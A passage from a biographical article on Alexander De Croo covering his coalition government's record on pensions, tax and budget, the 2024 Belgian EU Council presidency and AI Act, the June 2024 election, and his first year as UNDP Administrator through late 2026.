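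The coalition left wage policy largely unchanged. A 1996 law limits pay rises beyond automatic inflation adjustments, to keep Belgian labour costs in line with those of neighbouring countries. Delwit had expected a fight over how to interpret it, and the PS held the labour ministry, but the law stayed in place. The government instead allowed profitable companies to pay one-off bonuses.

### Pensions and tax

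The pensions minister was now Karine Lalieux of the PS. Before the election, her party had promised not to join a government unless it returned the statutory pension age to 65. Michel's government had decided to raise it to 66 in 2025 and 67 in 2030. Magnette dropped the promise during the coalition talks, saying the issue had not worked well in the campaign, and the PS focused on raising the minimum pension.

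The coalition raised the minimum pension in steps, towards €1,500 a month after a full career. It then needed two attempts at a wider reform. The agreement of July 2022 tied the minimum pension more closely to years actually worked and promised a bonus for people who kept working after they could have retired. The European Commission, which had made some of Belgium's recovery money conditional on pension reform, wanted more attention to the long-term cost. A second agreement in July 2023 settled the bonus and slowed the growth of the highest civil service pensions.

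Neither agreement linked the pension age to life expectancy, the feature of the Swedish system that De Croo had admired as minister in 2014. With the PS in the coalition, he probably could not have secured that link. The agreements made modest corrections and kept the pension age that another government had set.

Tax reform failed outright. In March 2023, Vincent Van Peteghem, the CD&V finance minister, proposed cutting taxes on work by about €6 billion and recovering much of the money elsewhere, partly through changes to VAT. The MR objected to the new taxes and wanted tougher measures to move unemployed people into work. The socialists would not accept those measures in exchange for a tax cut. Van Peteghem's plan shrank during the negotiations, and in July De Croo announced that there was no agreement.

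Days before the talks collapsed, Caroline Sägesser of CRISP, a Brussels political research centre, said that partners who had failed to agree on tax in two and a half years were unlikely to manage it "magically" in the months ahead (Legrand, 2023, *Le gros échec de la Vivaldi, c'est de ne pas avoir réussi*). She blamed the coalition agreement, which had not set out pension and tax reform in enough detail.

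### The budget and the judgement on the record

Belgium's public deficit fell from about 9% of gross domestic product in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, to about 4.5% in 2024, still well above the 2019 level of about 2%. Emergency spending declined, but energy support, pensions, automatic indexation and interest payments offset much of the savings. The liberals resisted higher taxes, while the socialists resisted cuts to social security. In July 2024 the EU opened an excessive deficit procedure, which puts a country's budget under closer supervision.

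De Croo also lost a member of his government from his own party over the budget. Eva De Bleeker, the Open Vld secretary of state for the budget, sent parliament tables for 2023 that contained errors. The dispute was mainly about the cost of the lower VAT on energy, which affected the true size of the deficit. Her corrected version contained different errors, and she resigned on 18 November 2022. Alexia Bertrand replaced her the same day, moving from the MR to Open Vld to take the job.

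More members of the government resigned in 2023. Sarah Schlitz of Ecolo, the secretary of state for gender equality, left in April after a row over her use of a personal logo on government projects. Van Quickenborne, by then justice minister, resigned in October after a gunman killed two Swedish football supporters in Brussels. Tunisia had asked for the gunman's extradition in 2022, and the Belgian authorities had not processed the request.

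Sägesser attributed the earlier departures partly to the coalition's appointment of too many people without federal experience. Only 30% of the cabinet had been ministers before, by Rihoux and colleagues' count. The N-VA was good at finding their mistakes, and party leaders outside the cabinet made matters worse by criticising a government to which their own parties belonged. Her main complaint was that Vivaldi had set out to show that federal Belgium still worked but had failed to convince the sceptics, above all in Flanders, because it reached so few agreements and the negotiations behind each were so chaotic.

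The first argument in the government's favour is that it lasted. Lefèvre, in *Terminus pour la Vivaldi*, counted 1,586 days, the eighth-longest term in Belgian history, and credited the government with remarkable stability. It was only a caretaker for the last eight months, so the figure slightly overstates its durability. But seven parties governed together through a pandemic, a war in Europe and an energy crisis, and none of them left the coalition the way De Croo's own party had left one in 2010. The OECD (2024) also described Belgian growth as solid and the economy as relatively resilient to the recent shocks.

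Both accounts can be right, since they measure different things. The government was fairly good at emergencies, when all seven parties wanted roughly the same outcome and had to act quickly, but poor at reforms that required one of them to give something up.

### The call for a regulatory pause

In May 2023 De Croo called for a pause in new European rules on the environment and health. His main target was the proposed Nature Restoration Law, which would require member states to repair damaged ecosystems. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, had asked for a "regulatory break" on environmental rules earlier that month.

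De Croo argued that the targets for greenhouse gas emissions should come first and that companies and farmers could absorb only so much at once. He did not propose to relax those targets, but he feared that if governments added new requirements on biodiversity, nitrogen, water and chemicals, people would lose patience with climate policy as well. He had reason to worry. In Flanders, which is densely built and intensively farmed, a dispute over nitrogen emissions from livestock had nearly brought down the regional government that winter.

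Ecolo and Groen were furious, not least because the prime minister had spoken without an agreed coalition position. Scientists and environmental groups attacked his argument. They said restoring nature was partly a climate measure, because peatlands, forests and healthy soils store carbon and soften floods and droughts. They also warned that damaged ecosystems usually become harder to repair over time, and that a pause would prolong people's exposure to chemicals that harm their health.

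De Croo had a fair point that there are limits to what people will accept, but he separated climate from nature too sharply. This was also the subject on which his government was least likely to support him. The EU adopted a weakened version of the Nature Restoration Law in June 2024, and Belgium abstained.

### Ukraine and Gaza

De Croo supported Ukraine from the start of the Russian invasion. He visited Kyiv on 26 November 2022 with his foreign minister, Hadja Lahbib, and promised continued Belgian help. In February 2024 he committed €200 million to a Czech initiative to buy artillery ammunition outside the EU. That May he signed a security agreement with President Volodymyr Zelensky that included 30 F-16 fighter aircraft by 2028 and at least €977 million in military aid for 2024.

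Belgium had an unusual source of money for this. Euroclear, a Brussels company that holds securities for banks and investors, had most of Russia's frozen central bank reserves on its books, and the government set aside the corporate tax on the earnings from those assets for Ukraine. Belgium's own defence budget caused more disagreement in the coalition. The liberals supported the NATO target of 2% of gross domestic product, the greens had other priorities and the socialists hesitated. The government eventually promised to reach the target by 2035, which left most of the extra spending to later governments.

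De Croo condemned the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and called for the release of the hostages, but in November he described Israel's bombing campaign in Gaza as "disproportionate". He also said that Belgium would "not take sides". Petra De Sutter, the Groen deputy prime minister, went further and called for sanctions against Israel. Later that month De Croo travelled to the Rafah border crossing with the Spanish prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, where both criticised the number of civilian deaths. Israel summoned the Belgian and Spanish ambassadors and accused the two leaders of supporting terrorism.

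## The EU presidency, election defeat and the United Nations, 2024–2026

### The Council presidency

Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the European Union from January to June 2024. The Council brings together ministers from the 27 member states and must agree on the text of most EU laws with the European Parliament. The presidency rotates every six months. The country holding it chairs most ministerial meetings, sets their agendas, drafts compromises and negotiates with Parliament for all the governments. It cannot propose laws, which is the European Commission's job, and it gets no extra vote. De Croo did not chair the summits of national leaders, which have had their own permanent president since 2009. In 2024 this was Charles Michel, under whom De Croo had served as deputy prime minister.

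A presidency's job is therefore mostly to finish things, and Belgium had little time. The European Parliament would stop passing laws in the spring, before elections in June. In *The speech of Belgian Prime Minister at European Parliament* (De Croo, 2024), delivered on 16 January, De Croo said that more than 150 files were still open and that the deadline was mid-April. His three broad aims were to protect people, strengthen the economy and prepare the EU for the future, including for the admission of new members.

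In the rest of the debate, De Croo warned that Europe would be on its own if the American elections brought back "America first", and he urged continued military support for Ukraine. He also wanted an "Industrial Deal" alongside the EU's Green Deal, arguing that China and the United States rewarded their industries for going green while Europe too often used "the stick". According to the European Parliament's *Belgium's Council Presidency* (2024), Benoît Lutgen, a Belgian Christian Democrat, replied that he regretted De Croo had not mentioned farmers, and Philippe Lamberts, a Belgian Green, said there should be no pause in the fight against climate change. Lamberts's wording was pointed, because De Croo had called for a regulatory pause the year before.

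On 12 April De Croo reviewed the presidency's progress with Lahbib, his foreign minister, and counted 67 completed legislative agreements, according to Agence Europe's *Belgian Presidency of EU Council hails its legislative successes*. The figure covers negotiations that ended during Belgium's first three and a half months in the presidency, many of which had begun years earlier under other presidencies. De Croo had said in January that Belgium would continue Spain's work.

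### The AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, is hard to credit to one presidency. The Commission proposed it in 2021. Negotiators for the Council and Parliament reached a political agreement on the night of 8 to 9 December 2023, after more than 37 hours of talks, while Spain held the presidency. In its work programme, quoted in Agence Europe's *AI, high-speed networks and cybersecurity*, Belgium promised only to "strive to finalise any remaining work".

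Some risk remained because the deal still had to become a legal text, and France and Germany had doubts about its rules for the large models behind systems such as chatbots. Ambassadors of all 27 countries endorsed the text on 2 February 2024, Parliament approved it in March, and ministers gave their final approval on 21 May. Mathieu Michel, the MR's state secretary for digitalisation, steered the approval procedure for the presidency, according to European Newsroom.

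The Act imposes stricter duties on riskier uses of AI. It bans some uses outright, including social scoring, manipulation of people's behaviour and predictive policing based on profiling. High-risk systems must meet a range of requirements before entering the EU market, while low-risk ones face only light transparency duties. Systems used only for military, defence or research purposes are exempt, according to Belga News Agency's *EU's AI Act gets green light*. The AI 4 Belgium experts had advised against this kind of general law in 2019.

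De Croo's part was indirect. He led the government that held the presidency, and Michel was attached to his office, so he can share the credit for an orderly finish. The Commission, Parliament and national governments worked out the law's content, mostly before January 2024. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, but the Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk systems, originally due in August 2026, until December 2027 or later.

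At the World Economic Forum in Davos that January, De Croo said he wanted regulation to leave room for experimentation but to be "very strict" once a product reaches the market, and compared this with the pharmaceutical sector (Belga News Agency's *De Croo discusses Middle East conflict with Qatar at Davos forum*). The distinction matches the Act's exemption for research. But a drug company needs permission to test a medicine on people, and has to show that it works before selling it. Regulating AI the same way would restrict some experiments too, and would probably be stricter than the Act, which lets the makers of many high-risk systems assess their own products.

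### The national plan and the citizens' panel

Belgium had adopted a national AI plan in 2022, three years after AI 4 Belgium's proposal. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* lists the plan's nine pillars: ethics, cybersecurity, competitiveness, the data economy, health care, mobility, the environment, training and public services. The federal departments for the economy and for administrative support lead the work. In May 2024 the government added a steering committee with members from the regions, universities, regulators and industry. It also added an independent ethics committee, which AI 4 Belgium's experts had wanted in 2019.

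The plan set overall ambitions, but most of the money came from elsewhere. The federal AI Fund for applied research has €3 million a year. Flanders invested €153.5 million in AI in 2024, with €35 million going to its own AI plan and the rest coming through ordinary research and innovation funding. The experts had asked for at least €80 million a year for all of Belgium. Flanders alone passed that figure if its ordinary research grants count, so Belgium did start spending, but largely through the Flemish government, which De Croo did not lead.

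The presidency also organised a citizens' panel on AI. The organisers sent 16,200 invitations and drew 60 people by lot from those who applied, taking account of age, gender, education, income and place of residence. The panel met in Brussels over three weekends between February and April 2024, heard from experts and wrote nine messages. Bürgerrat's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024) sets out these messages, which include keeping humans involved in decisions, taxing AI profits and exploring a universal income.

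Two of the messages concerned gaps in the AI Act, the first of which was the environment. The panel pointed to the energy, water and materials that AI consumes, and proposed an "eco-score" for applications and a "polluter pays" rule. *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics*, from the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU, overstates the gap when it states that the Act makes no mention of AI's environmental impact. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their energy consumption and encourages voluntary codes on sustainability. It sets no limits, however, so the panel's complaint was fair.

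The other gap concerned deepfakes, realistic fake images, sound or video made with AI. The Act generally requires people who publish them to disclose that they are artificial. The panel thought this too weak because deepfakes could damage trust in elections, and wanted them in the high-risk category, with sanctions.

The panel presented its report on 25 May, four days after ministers had approved the Act, so its members could influence only later policy. That was the organisers' stated purpose, and no institution had to act on the report. The timing was unfortunate for a presidency that wanted to put citizens "at the centre of the decision-making process".

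### The June 2024 election

Belgium held federal, regional and European elections on 9 June, with three weeks of the presidency left. Open Vld received about 380,000 votes for the Chamber, or 5.5% of the Belgian total, down from 8.5% in 2019. It won seven of the 150 seats, compared with 12 in 2019 and 13 in its 2010 defeat.

The other coalition parties had very different results.

| Party | Seats, 2019 | Seats, 2024 | Change |
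|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 14 | 20 | +6 |
| PS | 20 | 16 | −4 |
| Vooruit (sp.a in 2019) | 9 | 13 | +4 |
| CD&V | 12 | 11 | −1 |
| Open Vld | 12 | 7 | −5 |
| Groen | 8 | 6 | −2 |
| Ecolo | 13 | 3 | −10 |
| **Coalition total** | **88** | **76** | **−12** |

The coalition had taken office with 87 seats, not 88, because the PS had expelled one of its members of parliament earlier in 2020. After the 2024 election the seven parties still had a majority of one, and two of them had gained seats, so the result is hard to read as a plain verdict on the government. De Croo's own party was among the clear losers, despite holding the premiership. As prime minister, he had to defend every compromise, including those his voters disliked, while the MR could criticise the government it belonged to.

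De Croo announced on election night that he would resign. King Philippe accepted it the next day, which is normal after an election (Peoples Gazette, *Belgian king accepts prime minister's resignation after election defeat*, 2024). The N-VA had again come first, and De Wever took the lead in forming a government. De Croo's ministers stayed on as caretakers.

### Caretaker, member of parliament, candidate for the UN

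The caretaker period lasted almost eight months, which was short by recent Belgian standards. De Croo finished the Council presidency during this period and continued to represent Belgium abroad. On 22 September 2024 he spoke in New York at the UN Summit of the Future, where governments adopted a pact on international cooperation and a Global Digital Compact.

Most of De Croo's *Speech at the Opening of the UN Summit of the Future* (2024) was about human rights and the reform of development banks. On AI, he called for "robust public guardrails for high-risk applications" and said that every region should be able to contribute to research. He had described a principle in Davos, and he now offered the AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as an inspiration for others. He did not discuss whether countries with few regulators could enforce such elaborate laws, a question that became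 central to his next job.

De Wever took the oath as prime minister on 3 February 2025, and De Croo handed over power shortly afterwards, according to Belga News Agency's *De Wever and ministers sworn in at Palace*. Three parties from De Croo's coalition (the MR, CD&V and Vooruit) joined the new government. Open Vld went into opposition, and De Croo sat in the Chamber for less than a year.

In October 2025 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, chose De Croo to head UNDP (Lynch, 2025, *UN picks former Belgian prime minister to lead UNDP*). De Croo gave up his seat in parliament. The General Assembly usually confirms such a choice by acclamation, but Russia objected in November and asked for a recorded vote. The vote was 172 to none, with Russia abstaining.

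Russia gave two reasons, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly to Elect and Appoint Members to UN Development Programme* (2025): it opposed the practice of always choosing Westerners, and it questioned De Croo's impartiality because of his public statements. The first objection had some basis, since five of UNDP's nine previous heads were American and none came from Africa, Latin America, or South or East Asia. The second was unsurprising because De Croo had strongly supported Ukraine as prime minister. It remains relevant because UNDP works on repairing Ukraine's energy supply and he has briefed the Security Council on it. Still, no other country joined Russia, and the vote gave him a clear mandate until 1 December 2029.

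In May 2026 the broadcaster VRT reported, citing a government source, that De Croo and Wilmès could become Ministers of State later in the year. According to The Brussels Times' *Two former Belgian PMs could return as royal advisers during political crises*, Minister of State is an honorary, unpaid title. Its holders may sit on the Crown Council, which has met only five times, most recently in 1960. Monarchs have also sometimes asked them to help when parties could not form a government.

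### First months at UNDP

De Croo took office as UNDP Administrator on 2 December 2025. His predecessor, Achim Steiner of Germany, had left in June, and Haoliang Xu had run the agency in the interim. UNDP works in 170 countries and territories on issues including elections, mine clearance and electricity supply. UNDP's *Alexander De Croo begins new role as Administrator* (2025) listed a broader funding base as a key focus of his mandate. His first trips were to Qatar and Kenya, and at the Doha Forum he said he wanted to put development "back at the heart of geopolitics" (Johnson, *'Leveraging private capital, AI key to future development gains'*, 2025).

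UNDP's immediate problem was money. Donors tie most of its income to particular projects in particular countries. The agency can spend core funding as it sees fit, for instance to keep an office open in a country that donors have lost interest in. In *First Regular Session of the UNDP Executive Board 2026* (De Croo, 2026), a speech of 3 February, he put core contributions for 2025 at $442 million, out of a total of about $4.77 billion. For 2026 he expected $188 million less core funding than in 2024.

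In June, De Croo told UNDP's board that official development aid had fallen by 23.1% in 2025, the largest drop on record, and UNDP's core funding by 24% (UNDP, 2026). He called these "structural shifts", meaning that he did not expect the money to come back by itself.

He responded by presenting aid as being in donors' own interest. "Development is not a cost", he told the board in February, but an investment in stability. He argued that weak institutions and a lack of work lead to conflict, displacement and extremism, and that preventing these is cheaper than dealing with them afterwards. In July he took the argument to the EU, which was negotiating its next long-term budget. Euronews' *Defence and aid spending are 'two sides of the same coin'* (2026) reported his view that the budget should balance defence and aid, as both are crucial for European security.

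This is a sensible argument to make to governments that are cutting aid to pay for weapons, but it is hard to prove because nobody can count the wars that were prevented. Making security the reason for aid also gives a poor country whose troubles threaten nobody else a weaker claim than a less poor country close to Europe.

De Croo also proposed attracting private investment, with UNDP using small amounts of public money and advice to make projects safe enough for investors. He said $1 million in Afghanistan had "unlocked" $55 million in finance for small businesses. Such figures cover all the money raised for a project, including any that would have come anyway.

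### What he started and what he inherited

Most of the results that De Croo reports as Administrator predate his term. The 78 elections that UNDP supported took place between 2022 and 2025, and the Climate Promise, which helps countries write and carry out their climate plans, dates from 2019. The savings also began before he took office, when UNDP started to cut its budget and relocate staff in early 2025. He has continued a programme that moves some 400 positions to Bonn and Madrid and saves 17 to 20% per post.

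His own contribution so far is mainly a choice of priorities. In June he presented five "flagships" for carrying out the agency's 2026–2029 plan:

- recovery from crises
- jobs, mainly for young people
- a new phase of the Climate Promise
- governance
- an Investment Accelerator to turn national plans into projects that investors will finance

In May he also launched a cooperation agreement with the UN refugee agency. He had promised to stay close to the field, and his visits included Syria, Jamaica and Thailand. It is too early to judge the flagships, which build on existing work and had barely started when he announced them.

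### AI at the United Nations

UNDP's work on AI also began before De Croo arrived. Its main annual report, published in May 2025 under Steiner, was about AI and human development. Global Issues' *'Alarming' slowdown in human development* (2025) described the report as "strikingly upbeat" about the technology. By June 2026 the agency was helping more than 30 countries to use AI responsibly and more than 130 with digitalisation in general.

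De Croo told the board in February that technology "is not neutral" and that unchecked innovation could deepen exclusion and concentrate power. He developed this argument in July 2026 in Shanghai, where he was part of Guterres's delegation to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (UNDP, 2026). He said the greatest risk was that AI would arrive before the institutions, trust, skills and safeguards needed to make it work for people, and that most countries were already adopting it faster than they could govern it. He also called for smaller, more frugal models where these are good enough, so that better AI does not always require more energy. The citizens' panel had raised the same concern about energy two years earlier.

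This is close to the opposite of what De Croo wrote in 2019, when the only risk he raised in his preface to the AI 4 Belgium strategy was that Belgium would move too slowly. Part of the change probably comes from his job. In 2019 he was a minister trying to attract investment to a rich country, but as head of UNDP he speaks for countries that will mostly buy AI from abroad and have few people to supervise it. He had also been fairly cautious as development minister in 2016, so the warning was not entirely new.

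UNDP's account of De Croo's remarks in Shanghai does not mention EU law, which he used as a model in New York. It also does not mention state surveillance or jobs. A UN official has good reason not to promote one region's rules, particularly as a guest in China, but that leaves open what the safeguards should be. He said that countries need more capacity to govern AI, but did not say which uses they should forbid. He also did not discuss the dangers that the most capable systems might pose, such as their use in attacks or a loss of human control, in Davos, New York or Shanghai.

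De Croo is also a member of the AI for Good Global Commission, which the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, helped to launch. It has more than 40 founding members, including heads of state, company directors and heads of other UN agencies (ITEdgeNews). Paul Kagame, president of Rwanda, and Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, co-chair it. The commission first met in Geneva in July 2026, according to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). The commission's *About Us* lists its subjects as trust in AI, access to it and its use against global problems. The members meet once a year and issue "calls to action", so the seat gives De Croo a platform but no power to make rules.

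### The poverty warning and COP31

In October 2026 De Croo warned that rising energy prices, tighter credit and El Niño, a climate pattern that brings drought to many farming regions, could push millions of people into poverty. UNDP estimated that the number could reach 130 million worldwide that year if the rise in energy and food prices were passed on to consumers in full (The Brussels Times, *Belgian ex-PM De Croo warns energy crisis risks worsening poverty worldwide*, 2026).

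In most countries, governments had subsidised fuel after the conflict in the Middle East drove up oil and gas prices. The figure of 130 million is therefore closer to an estimate of what the subsidies were preventing than to a forecast. De Croo's main point was that the subsidies could not last. Governments were funding them with money meant for health, education and renewable energy, and some had already cut them despite the risk of unrest. De Croo compared their position to having to "repair your roof whilst the house is on fire". The International Monetary Fund recommends directing such help to the poorest, but many of these countries lack the tax records or administration to identify them.

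In November the annual UN climate conference, COP31, ended in Antalya without consensus. In *Statement by Alexander De Croo, Administrator UN Development Programme* (De Croo, 2026), issued on 22 November, he shared Guterres's disappointment without blaming any country and added, "Consensus or no consensus, the work continues." He said UNDP would keep supporting 150 countries with their Paris Agreement commitments and, at Guterres's request, help put into practice the previous conference's roadmaps on fossil fuels and deforestation.

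The rest of the statement lists UNDP programmes, including small electricity grids in 21 African countries and a community project fund that dates from 1992. The Investment Accelerator is the only item he had introduced himself, five months earlier.
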